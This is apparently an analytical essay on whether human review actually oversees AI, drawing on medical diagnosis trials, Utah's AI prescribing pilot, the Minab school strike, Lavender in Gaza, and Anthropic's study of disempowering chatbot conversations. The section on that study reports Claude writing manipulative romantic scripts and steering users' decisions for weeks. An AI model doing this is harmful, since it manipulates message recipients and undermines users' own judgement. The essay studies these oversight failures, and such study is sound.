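Ihsan Qazi's research team has run two randomised trials on this. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a difference of 14 percentage points.

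That is a large effect for people who had just taken a course on the subject. However, the comparison group received error-free advice, so part of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

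The traffic light came from averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from these other models pointing physicians to the cases that needed attention. This is a sensible use of a physician's limited time, but if all three models miss the same error, the light will be green when the advice is wrong. A physician who has learned to rely on the lights may then look less carefully than one who never had them.

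### Cognitive surrender in the general public

Outside medicine, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave gave people seven short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

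In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the problems. They were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people working alone.

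When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates how much they deferred to it, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

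Another experiment tested whether people do better when they have a reason to be careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The figures below cover the problems where people consulted the chatbot.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 7.6 points |
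| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 34.5 points |

The first column is the catch rate. People rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Hospitals would struggle to copy this. A physician may learn of a missed diagnosis months later, or never. The chatbot in the experiment was also wrong half the time, which gave people many mistakes to learn from. Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Time pressure, which physicians often face, lowered accuracy. In a separate experiment, a 30-second limit per problem cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% and also lowered accuracy among people with the chatbot.

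### When an override helps

Following the AI looked like a failing in these experiments, where the researchers set the AI's error rate far higher than that of a good current system. If the AI is usually right, a physician who follows it may be serving the patient well.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which starts from a patient's initial complaint and decides which questions to ask and which tests to order. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 emergency cases, the AI scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, and the tests the AI chose would have cost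 between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

To see what this implies for oversight, let *d* be the share of cases in which the physician and the AI disagree. Within those cases, let *h* be the probability that the physician is right and *m* the probability that the AI is. Where the two agree, it makes no difference who decides. If the physician overrides the AI whenever they disagree, accuracy therefore changes by

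*d*(*h* − *m*)

compared with leaving the decision to the AI. Overriding helps only if *h* is greater than *m*, meaning that when the two disagree, the physician is right more often than the AI. On the hard cases in Microsoft's study, the change would be 36.1 − 83.2, a loss of 47 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases.

A sensible physician would not override the AI every time, though, so the condition applies only to the cases they choose to override. Suppose the physician's errors and the AI's were independent. In 1,000 of the hard cases, only the AI would be right in about 532 and only the physician in about 61. A physician who overrode the AI in just those 61 would get more cases right than the AI, even though the AI is far more accurate than they are. The true number is probably smaller than 61, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But a physician may know something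 that isn't in the file, such as that the patient misunderstood a question, and this is a better reason to override than a general feeling that the diagnosis looks wrong.

Microsoft's study compared physicians with the AI rather than having them supervise it, so it does not measure how often they catch its errors. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases came from selected files of patients who had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. When a file did not contain the answer to a question, the software could make one up. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the others may be wrong too. The study did not follow patients after treatment. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system directly. These limits make the exact size of the gap between physicians and the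 AI uncertain, but it is so wide that a generalist who freely overrode the AI on cases like these would almost certainly make more mistakes.

### What average accuracy hides

Deferring to an AI can raise physicians' average accuracy and still remove the check on its rare failures. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients. In 9,990 ordinary cases, the AI is right 90% of the time and physicians alone are right 80% of the time. In the other ten, a fault feeds the AI another patient's scan. The AI gets all ten wrong, but physicians who examine the patient and reach their own diagnosis get six right.

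| | Ordinary cases right | Faulty cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide alone | 7,992 | 6 | 7,998 |
| Physicians always defer | 8,991 | 0 | 8,991 |

By deferring, the physicians get 999 more ordinary cases right but miss all six faults they would otherwise have caught. Someone looking only at average accuracy would see it rise from 80% to 90% and conclude that the hospital had become safer, which may be true. If all errors do equal harm, deference is clearly better, and it remains better unless a missed fault is more than about 167 times as harmful as an ordinary misdiagnosis. A missed fault won't be that harmful if the patient has a mild skin complaint, but a fatal dose of a drug could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment.

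Ideally, physicians would defer to the AI in ordinary cases and override it in faulty ones, but the heart-sound study suggests that they often wouldn't be able to tell the two apart. Experience may make this harder. A physician who has overruled the AI twenty times and been wrong eighteen times has learned to defer, which helps in ordinary cases but makes the physician less likely to override the AI in faulty ones.

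Malpractice law may also discourage physicians from overriding an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research which found that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A physician with good grounds for doubt may then accept the AI's diagnosis because it is easier to defend, even though, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, they still have the power to intervene.

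Schlicker and colleagues propose that physicians share responsibility with hospitals and developers, who can monitor thousands of results and notice changes that no single physician would. They mention tracking changes in how common a diagnosis is, which would detect some faults, such as an AI that suddenly labels nearly everyone healthy. But it would have missed the AI's failure in their own experiment. In the last block, the AI labelled all five normal sounds abnormal and all five abnormal sounds normal, so it still labelled half the sounds abnormal, which was the correct share. Someone would have had to compare individual recommendations with the true diagnoses to detect the failure.

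### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot programme in Utah reduces the physician's role in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by an AI. Patients photograph their face and enter their medical history, and the AI chooses from eight creams and gels. Utah suspended its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

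Only the first stage has a human in the loop, because in later stages the prescription takes effect before anyone reviews it. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, even though no clinician writes it.

At each stage, physicians are more likely to find an error if they review more prescriptions or if errors are more common. If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong, and the reviewer recognises every wrong one, the chance of finding at least one in *n* reviews is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table's figures for the last stage are based on the assumption that the physician checks 100 of 1,000 prescriptions a month.

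| Stage | Can review stop the prescription? | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 20 is wrong | If 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Yes | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Next 400 patients | No | Over 99% | 98% | 33% |
| Monthly sample of 100 | No | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The first stage would show whether the AI often prescribes badly, and only this stage protects the patient whose prescription is under review. But it provides little evidence about rare errors. If physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find nothing wrong in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

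In the second stage, a physician may notice a pattern, such as the AI repeatedly overlooking a reason not to use a certain gel, and have the company fix it for later patients. The monthly sample is suited to finding faults that affect many patients at once, for example after a software update, but any single bad prescription has up to a 90% chance of never being reviewed. The 63% chance of finding a 1-in-100 error during the first stage also assumes that the reviewer catches every error they see. With the 58% catch rate from the heart-sound study, that chance would drop to 44%.

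This may be enough for acne creams. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the pilot excludes pills and severe acne. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design but covers medicines with more serious risks. According to Fortune (2026), physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and then a 10% sample. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 250 reviews would have only a 22% chance of including a dangerous one. The state's medical licensing board objected that nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk. Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list.

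Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours and must also report how often physicians agree with the AI, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The agreement rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, especially if physicians see the AI's choice first. Physicians could examine the photographs and write down their own prescription before seeing the AI's. In the heart-sound study, forming a view first did not improve physicians' final decisions, but it gave the researchers an independent measure of what physicians thought, which would also be useful to Utah.

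The state could also measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends to any executive who relies on human review. The first 100 patients would be a good time to do this, since the company could add invented patients with unsuitable prescriptions that no pharmacy would receive. A high catch rate would make a clean record from the real patients much more convincing.

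Once the monthly samples begin, patients become the main check. Nolla's chief medical adviser explains in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients report their progress every week, and anyone who isn't improving goes to a clinician. This should catch a treatment that plainly fails, but a patient whose skin slowly clears can't know whether a different cream would have worked sooner.

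## Officers approving AI-recommended targets: the school strike in Minab

An officer who approves a missile strike usually knows the target only from a file, whereas a physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The US military's file wrongly listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

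Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed in the strike, while Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg account carried by the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with several officials who worked on the inquiry. CNN spoke to three people who knew how commanders had approved the targets. Many other news stories repeat one of these two accounts and so are not independent confirmation. The satellite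 images of the school are public, as are the statements of Palantir, whose software helped to select targets.

### From the database to the missile

Officers call the steps from intelligence to launch the "kill chain". It starts with MIDB, a database from the 1980s that analysts update largely by hand. Bloomberg obtained the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for all target lists and no-strike lists (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the military uses both.

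US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, feeds potential targets into Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps Maven identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

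The proposed targets then go through a chain of human review that has traditionally included imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Minab site passed through the whole chain labeled as an IRGC facility, and according to The New Indian Express, confidence in that label stayed high throughout.

| Person | What they reportedly had | What they reportedly lacked |
|---|---|---|
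| Analyst in 2019 | Images showing changes at the site | A tool connected to the targeting database |
| Staff preparing targets in Maven | The label "IRGC facility" | The analyst's remark |
| Senior officers approving targets | The same label, and a warning that records were out of date | The analyst's remark and a fresh check of the site |

Nobody has reported how much of the underlying intelligence the lawyers or the launch crews could see.

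The warning in the last row comes from CNN's sources. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian retelling of the CNN report, reports that the targeting system displayed messages warning that information was years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any target with such a message before it could go on the list. CNN's sources say senior commanders gave that approval for the sake of "expediency".

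### How the error survived

In 2013 the school and the naval base shared a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one corrected the record.

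Reports disagree about how old the intelligence was. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery nobody had updated for seven years, while CNN's sources said the information on the site was more than ten years old. The age affects how much blame the reviewers deserve. A picture from 2013 would have given them no reason for doubt, but one from 2019 should have shown the same walls and playground as the 2018 commercial image.

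The government wanted an overwhelming first assault, and negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before it. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Analysts first updated the records of whatever seemed most dangerous to American forces, mainly missile sites and aircraft. They left fixed sites until later because these would not move, and had not updated many of those records when the bombing began.

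Maven nevertheless recommended the Minab site as a target for the first day. The planners therefore used one standard to rank targets for attack and another to rank them for checking, and neither was the likelihood of killing civilians by mistake. A building that has stood in the same place for years is also the easiest kind of target to check in advance. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, similarly argues in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that haste is harder to excuse with planned targets, especially when a country chooses to start the operation rather than responding to an attack.

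After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less risky ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because Centcom chose not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

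Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never promised.

### How much time there was for each target

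The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds (86,400 ÷ 1,000). This rate doesn't measure how long each review took, because reviewers could work in parallel and start days or months before the strikes.

Suppose *N* targets reach a stage of review where *m* reviewers each work for *h* hours, and *r* of them have to look at every target. The average time that a reviewer can spend on one target is then

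*t* = *mh* / (*rN*)

The table uses 1,000 targets and one reviewer per target. The staffing figures are invented, since Centcom has not published the real ones.

| Reviewers | Hours each | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 24 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 36 (three 12-hour days) | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 160 (twenty 8-hour days) | 96 minutes |
| 1 commander | 36 (three 12-hour days) | 130 seconds |

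Extra staff help at most stages, but not if a single commander has to approve the whole list. Even working three long days with no other duties, that commander would have about two minutes per target. But commanders can delegate, and nobody has reported how many officers shared the approvals.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Minab compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. By his account, people would have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks. These additions would have left the same reviewers less time for each target.

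Officials cited by Bloomberg say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That figure describes how quickly staff could put together a list, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. Calculating that would require knowing how many people worked at each stage, how long they worked, and how many candidates they looked at, including those they rejected.

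The average may also be misleading. Ten reviewers with 36 hours each have 360 hours in total. If they spent 270 of those hours on the 300 targets most dangerous to American forces, each of these would get 54 minutes, and the other 700 would get less than eight minutes each. CNN's account suggests that reviewers did divide their time in this way, and that the Minab site was among the targets that got less of it.

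Planning ahead helps less as a war goes on, because once commanders have used up the list of targets they prepared in peacetime, their reviewers have to approve new ones as fast as the forces strike them. After one month, forces had struck 13,000 targets, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about 430 a day, or one every 200 seconds.

More time would have helped at Minab only if a reviewer had used it to check a different source. Rereading the words "IRGC facility" would have added nothing new. Comparing an old satellite image with a recent one or searching the internet might have taken a few minutes. Reuters found the school just by looking through Iranian business listings.

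### Whether the fault lay with people or software

Officials cited by Bloomberg blame several things, including "overreliance" on AI. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who keep the target lists, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software can search far more material than analysts can. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, also told Military Times that the AI was not the main problem, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

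These readings are largely compatible. People kept an inaccurate record, and others who might have questioned it relied on software to do so. It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. A slower process would have used the same record with the same label. But it would also have meant a shorter list for the first day or a later start to the war, and the site might have been dropped or its record updated. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, though, so its supposed facility might have been included anyway.

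CNN's account does not fit easily with the explanation that people simply trusted a machine too much. If senior commanders overrode warnings in the databases, they ignored a computer that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias. Both may have happened, with junior staff waiting for Maven to flag a problem while their superiors dismissed flags from other systems. The warnings may also have become too common to be useful. If most of the Iranian records carried one, a commander who took them all seriously would have had to drop much of the list or ask for more time. That would explain why someone approved the Minab site without singling it out, but it would be a poor excuse, because the right response to the warnings was to ask for more time.

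Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are inconclusive about the Minab strike because they are old and concern recognising objects in images, while the Minab site came from a database entry.

### Whether a human decision amounts to oversight

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision at Minab too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Neither statement is a record of who approved the target, but no public account contradicts them.

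If they are true, the missiles could not have flown without a person's consent. That would rule out a machine acting alone, which many people feared in the days after the strike. It would not show whether the person would have refused a bad target, and in this case nobody did. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon the better question of whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target.

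One failure can't show how often the officers caught errors, and they may have removed dozens of other unsuitable sites from the list. Albergotti's experts say the officers would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school, so they probably weren't proxies for every kind of error. But they approved a school that was labelled as a naval base. Software can easily catch a correctly labelled school by comparing the target list with the no-strike list. Human reviewers add most by catching mislabelled sites, and for that they need information from somewhere other than the target's record.

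Adding more reviewers does not help if they all depend on the same record. Suppose five people review a target, and each has a 50% chance of noticing that it is a school. If they work from separate sources, so that their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all read the same outdated entry and check nothing else, five reviewers are no more likely to catch the error than one. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officers had the power to intervene but not the knowledge, though according to CNN they knew their information was out of date.

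The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander who personally approves a strike but skips a feasible check has still broken the rule. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission concluded that the US had failed in its duty to verify the school's status and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though Hindustan Times notes that its report is not binding.

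Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be responsible for any strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". That responsibility is meant to give commanders a reason to be careful, but it could also make one officer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures that one US official said went back years. So far nobody has publicly taken responsibility.

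The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. After a significant attack, analysts normally complete a three-stage assessment, and the third stage brings together all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. But Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, while its commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after such harm.

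Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags anything that might disqualify a target. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with it. The addition is sensible, given that a classifier did much better than human testers at stopping dangerous commands. However, staff who used to be wrong to expect Maven to flag stale data now have reason to expect it, and may check even less themselves. Centcom could measure this effect by planting a few mislabelled schools and hospitals in exercises run with and without the new function.

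### Lavender and the 20-second check

An earlier case comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed intelligence officers described the system, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

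The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. From then on, they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check the person was a man. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds each, a single officer could clear 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. Both of those errors reportedly occurred. An officer who made only this check was fully a proxy for the system when it wrongly marked a man.

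The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law. The officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure came from their recollections of their own practice, so outsiders can't tell how common that practice was.

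The figure is still stronger evidence than the 86 seconds from Iran, because it directly describes how long a review took. The source of the error also differs. In Gaza, if the officers are right, software made the judgement that needed checking, whereas at Minab people supplied the label and the software passed it on. An officer who spent longer on a Lavender target could look at the intelligence behind the score. At Minab, the intelligence behind the label was out of date, so a reviewer would have had to look outside the file.

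### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its January 2023 revision requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

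The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government calls it a flexible term and says the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but a person does not have to control it by hand. It sets no minimum time for a decision or amount of independent information.

The directive covers weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. The Tomahawks flew to a place that people had approved. Based on the public accounts, the Minab strike therefore seems compatible with the directive's requirement for weapon design, even if every officer in the chain relied on Maven completely.

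The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, after the strike. Under the revised doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to attack and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Each regional command is also to consider criteria for positively identifying a target. But target vetting, in which officials assess whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, remains an "optional process" that the commander may start once there is a target list.

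A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a planned campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but public accounts do not establish whether it vetted the Minab site. In July, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) sent Hegseth a letter asking what procedures exist for handling analysts' concerns and re-reviewing old targets. If CNN's sources are right, a requirement to vet any target whose record carries a warning would have applied to Minab, and commanders could still have moved quickly on the other targets.

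## People who send the messages and follow the plans a chatbot writes for them

Nobody appoints chatbot users to oversee what the chatbot writes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry text from their sister has no oversight training, no colleague to consult and no procedure to follow. But the chatbot can't contact the sister, so its reply reaches her only if the user sends it, and nobody else will check it first.

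In some ways this user is better placed than the officers who approved the Minab strike. The user has known the sister for years, while the chatbot has only what they have typed about her. They can also easily reject a draft by not sending it. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, they have the power to intervene and much of the knowledge they need. Their self-control is more doubtful, since people often ask for this kind of help when they are upset.

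### How researchers searched 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of such users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic and analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the study mostly measured three kinds of potential for disempowerment. Reality distortion potential arises when a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot agrees that the government is following them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential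 arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to tell a partner.

A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of disempowerment potential, from "none" to "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered, such as regret over a message they had sent. Software then grouped similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

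The table shows the levels for action distortion, with frequencies that Anthropic published alongside the study.

| Level | What the user hands over | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Minor decisions, such as when to send a message, while keeping the final say | About 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | Significant but isolated decisions or actions | About 1 in 113 |
| Severe | Many decisions and actions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

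When people rated a sample of the conversations, Opus's rating was within one level of theirs over 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

### Scripts, timings and next steps

In conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, the most common pattern was complete scripting, where Claude wrote something ready to use and the user appeared to use it unchanged. Most of these scripts were about personal relationships, followed by careers and money.

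One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing ("wait 3-4 hours", "send at 18h"), estimated the chances of success, and suggested when to move on to physical contact. Some of the tactics were manipulative. The users asked for "the script", sent it with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction. In another group, some users said they couldn't think for themselves and asked Claude to do it for them.

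In these conversations, the user delivers Claude's messages and brings back the replies, much as a computer runs a coding agent's commands and returns the results. Claude can steer a courtship for weeks this way without being able to contact the other person itself. How much users handed over to Claude usually stayed about the same throughout a conversation, but in a substantial number of cases it grew.

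Some users later regretted what they had sent. One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. It includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The model that wrote the summaries avoided verbatim quotation, so these phrases illustrate the kind of thing users wrote but may not be anyone's exact words.

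### How often it happens

Opus found signs of realised action distortion in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. Roughly 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, so about 2% of those showed signs that it had been realised.

Relationship and lifestyle conversations were much riskier than average. About 8% had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds (a chart on Anthropic's website shows about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% in software development. People who ask for help with code usually want it to work and care little who wrote it, while how they speak to a partner is much more personal.

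Even a very low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. If 0.018% of them showed signs of realised action distortion, that would be 18,000 conversations a day, though some would involve the same people. That rate is for Claude and may not hold for other chatbots, which have different users and respond differently to the same request.

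Users seem to like these conversations. The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion received more approval than average, but those with signs of realised action distortion received far less. A thumbs up is as weak a sign of good oversight as an approved permission prompt, because people may give it before they learn how the recipient reacted to the message.

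The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. People may also have become more willing to discuss painful subjects, or different kinds of users may have begun leaving ratings.

These ratings could create the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear for coding agents, in which training favours whatever users approve. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this using a standard preference model, which predicts the response people would prefer and is used to train chatbots. They generated 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as the rest. This is less alarming than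 the raw ratings would suggest, but it means that the preference model doesn't discourage such responses.

### What the transcripts cannot show

Each transcript covers only one conversation. Someone who sends a scripted message and regrets it a month later will probably tell a friend rather than reopen the chat. Others may never realise that the message misrepresented them. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat 0.018% as a probable minimum.

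Other errors could make the figures too high. Only about 250 conversations received a severe rating for action distortion. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 10,000, about 150 of the 250 would be false alarms. Regret is also an imperfect sign that a message went against the sender's values. Some of these users had been blocked or rejected, and a person whose message fails has a reason to disown it, even if they meant it when they sent it. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

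A randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of what people do after the chat ends. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. This suggests that part of the 75.6% reflects suggestions that were easy to follow or a wish to give an agreeable answer.

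People were not clearly more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% followed advice when their problem was very severe. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

The trial measured how often participants followed the model's advice, which doesn't show how often they would have caught bad advice. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed harmful advice before participants saw it. Following three-quarters of mostly sensible advice may be quite reasonable.

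### Delegation that a person would endorse

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with whether people who defer end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that go against their own values. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let another person decide for them. They also think it matters little if people lose a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars.

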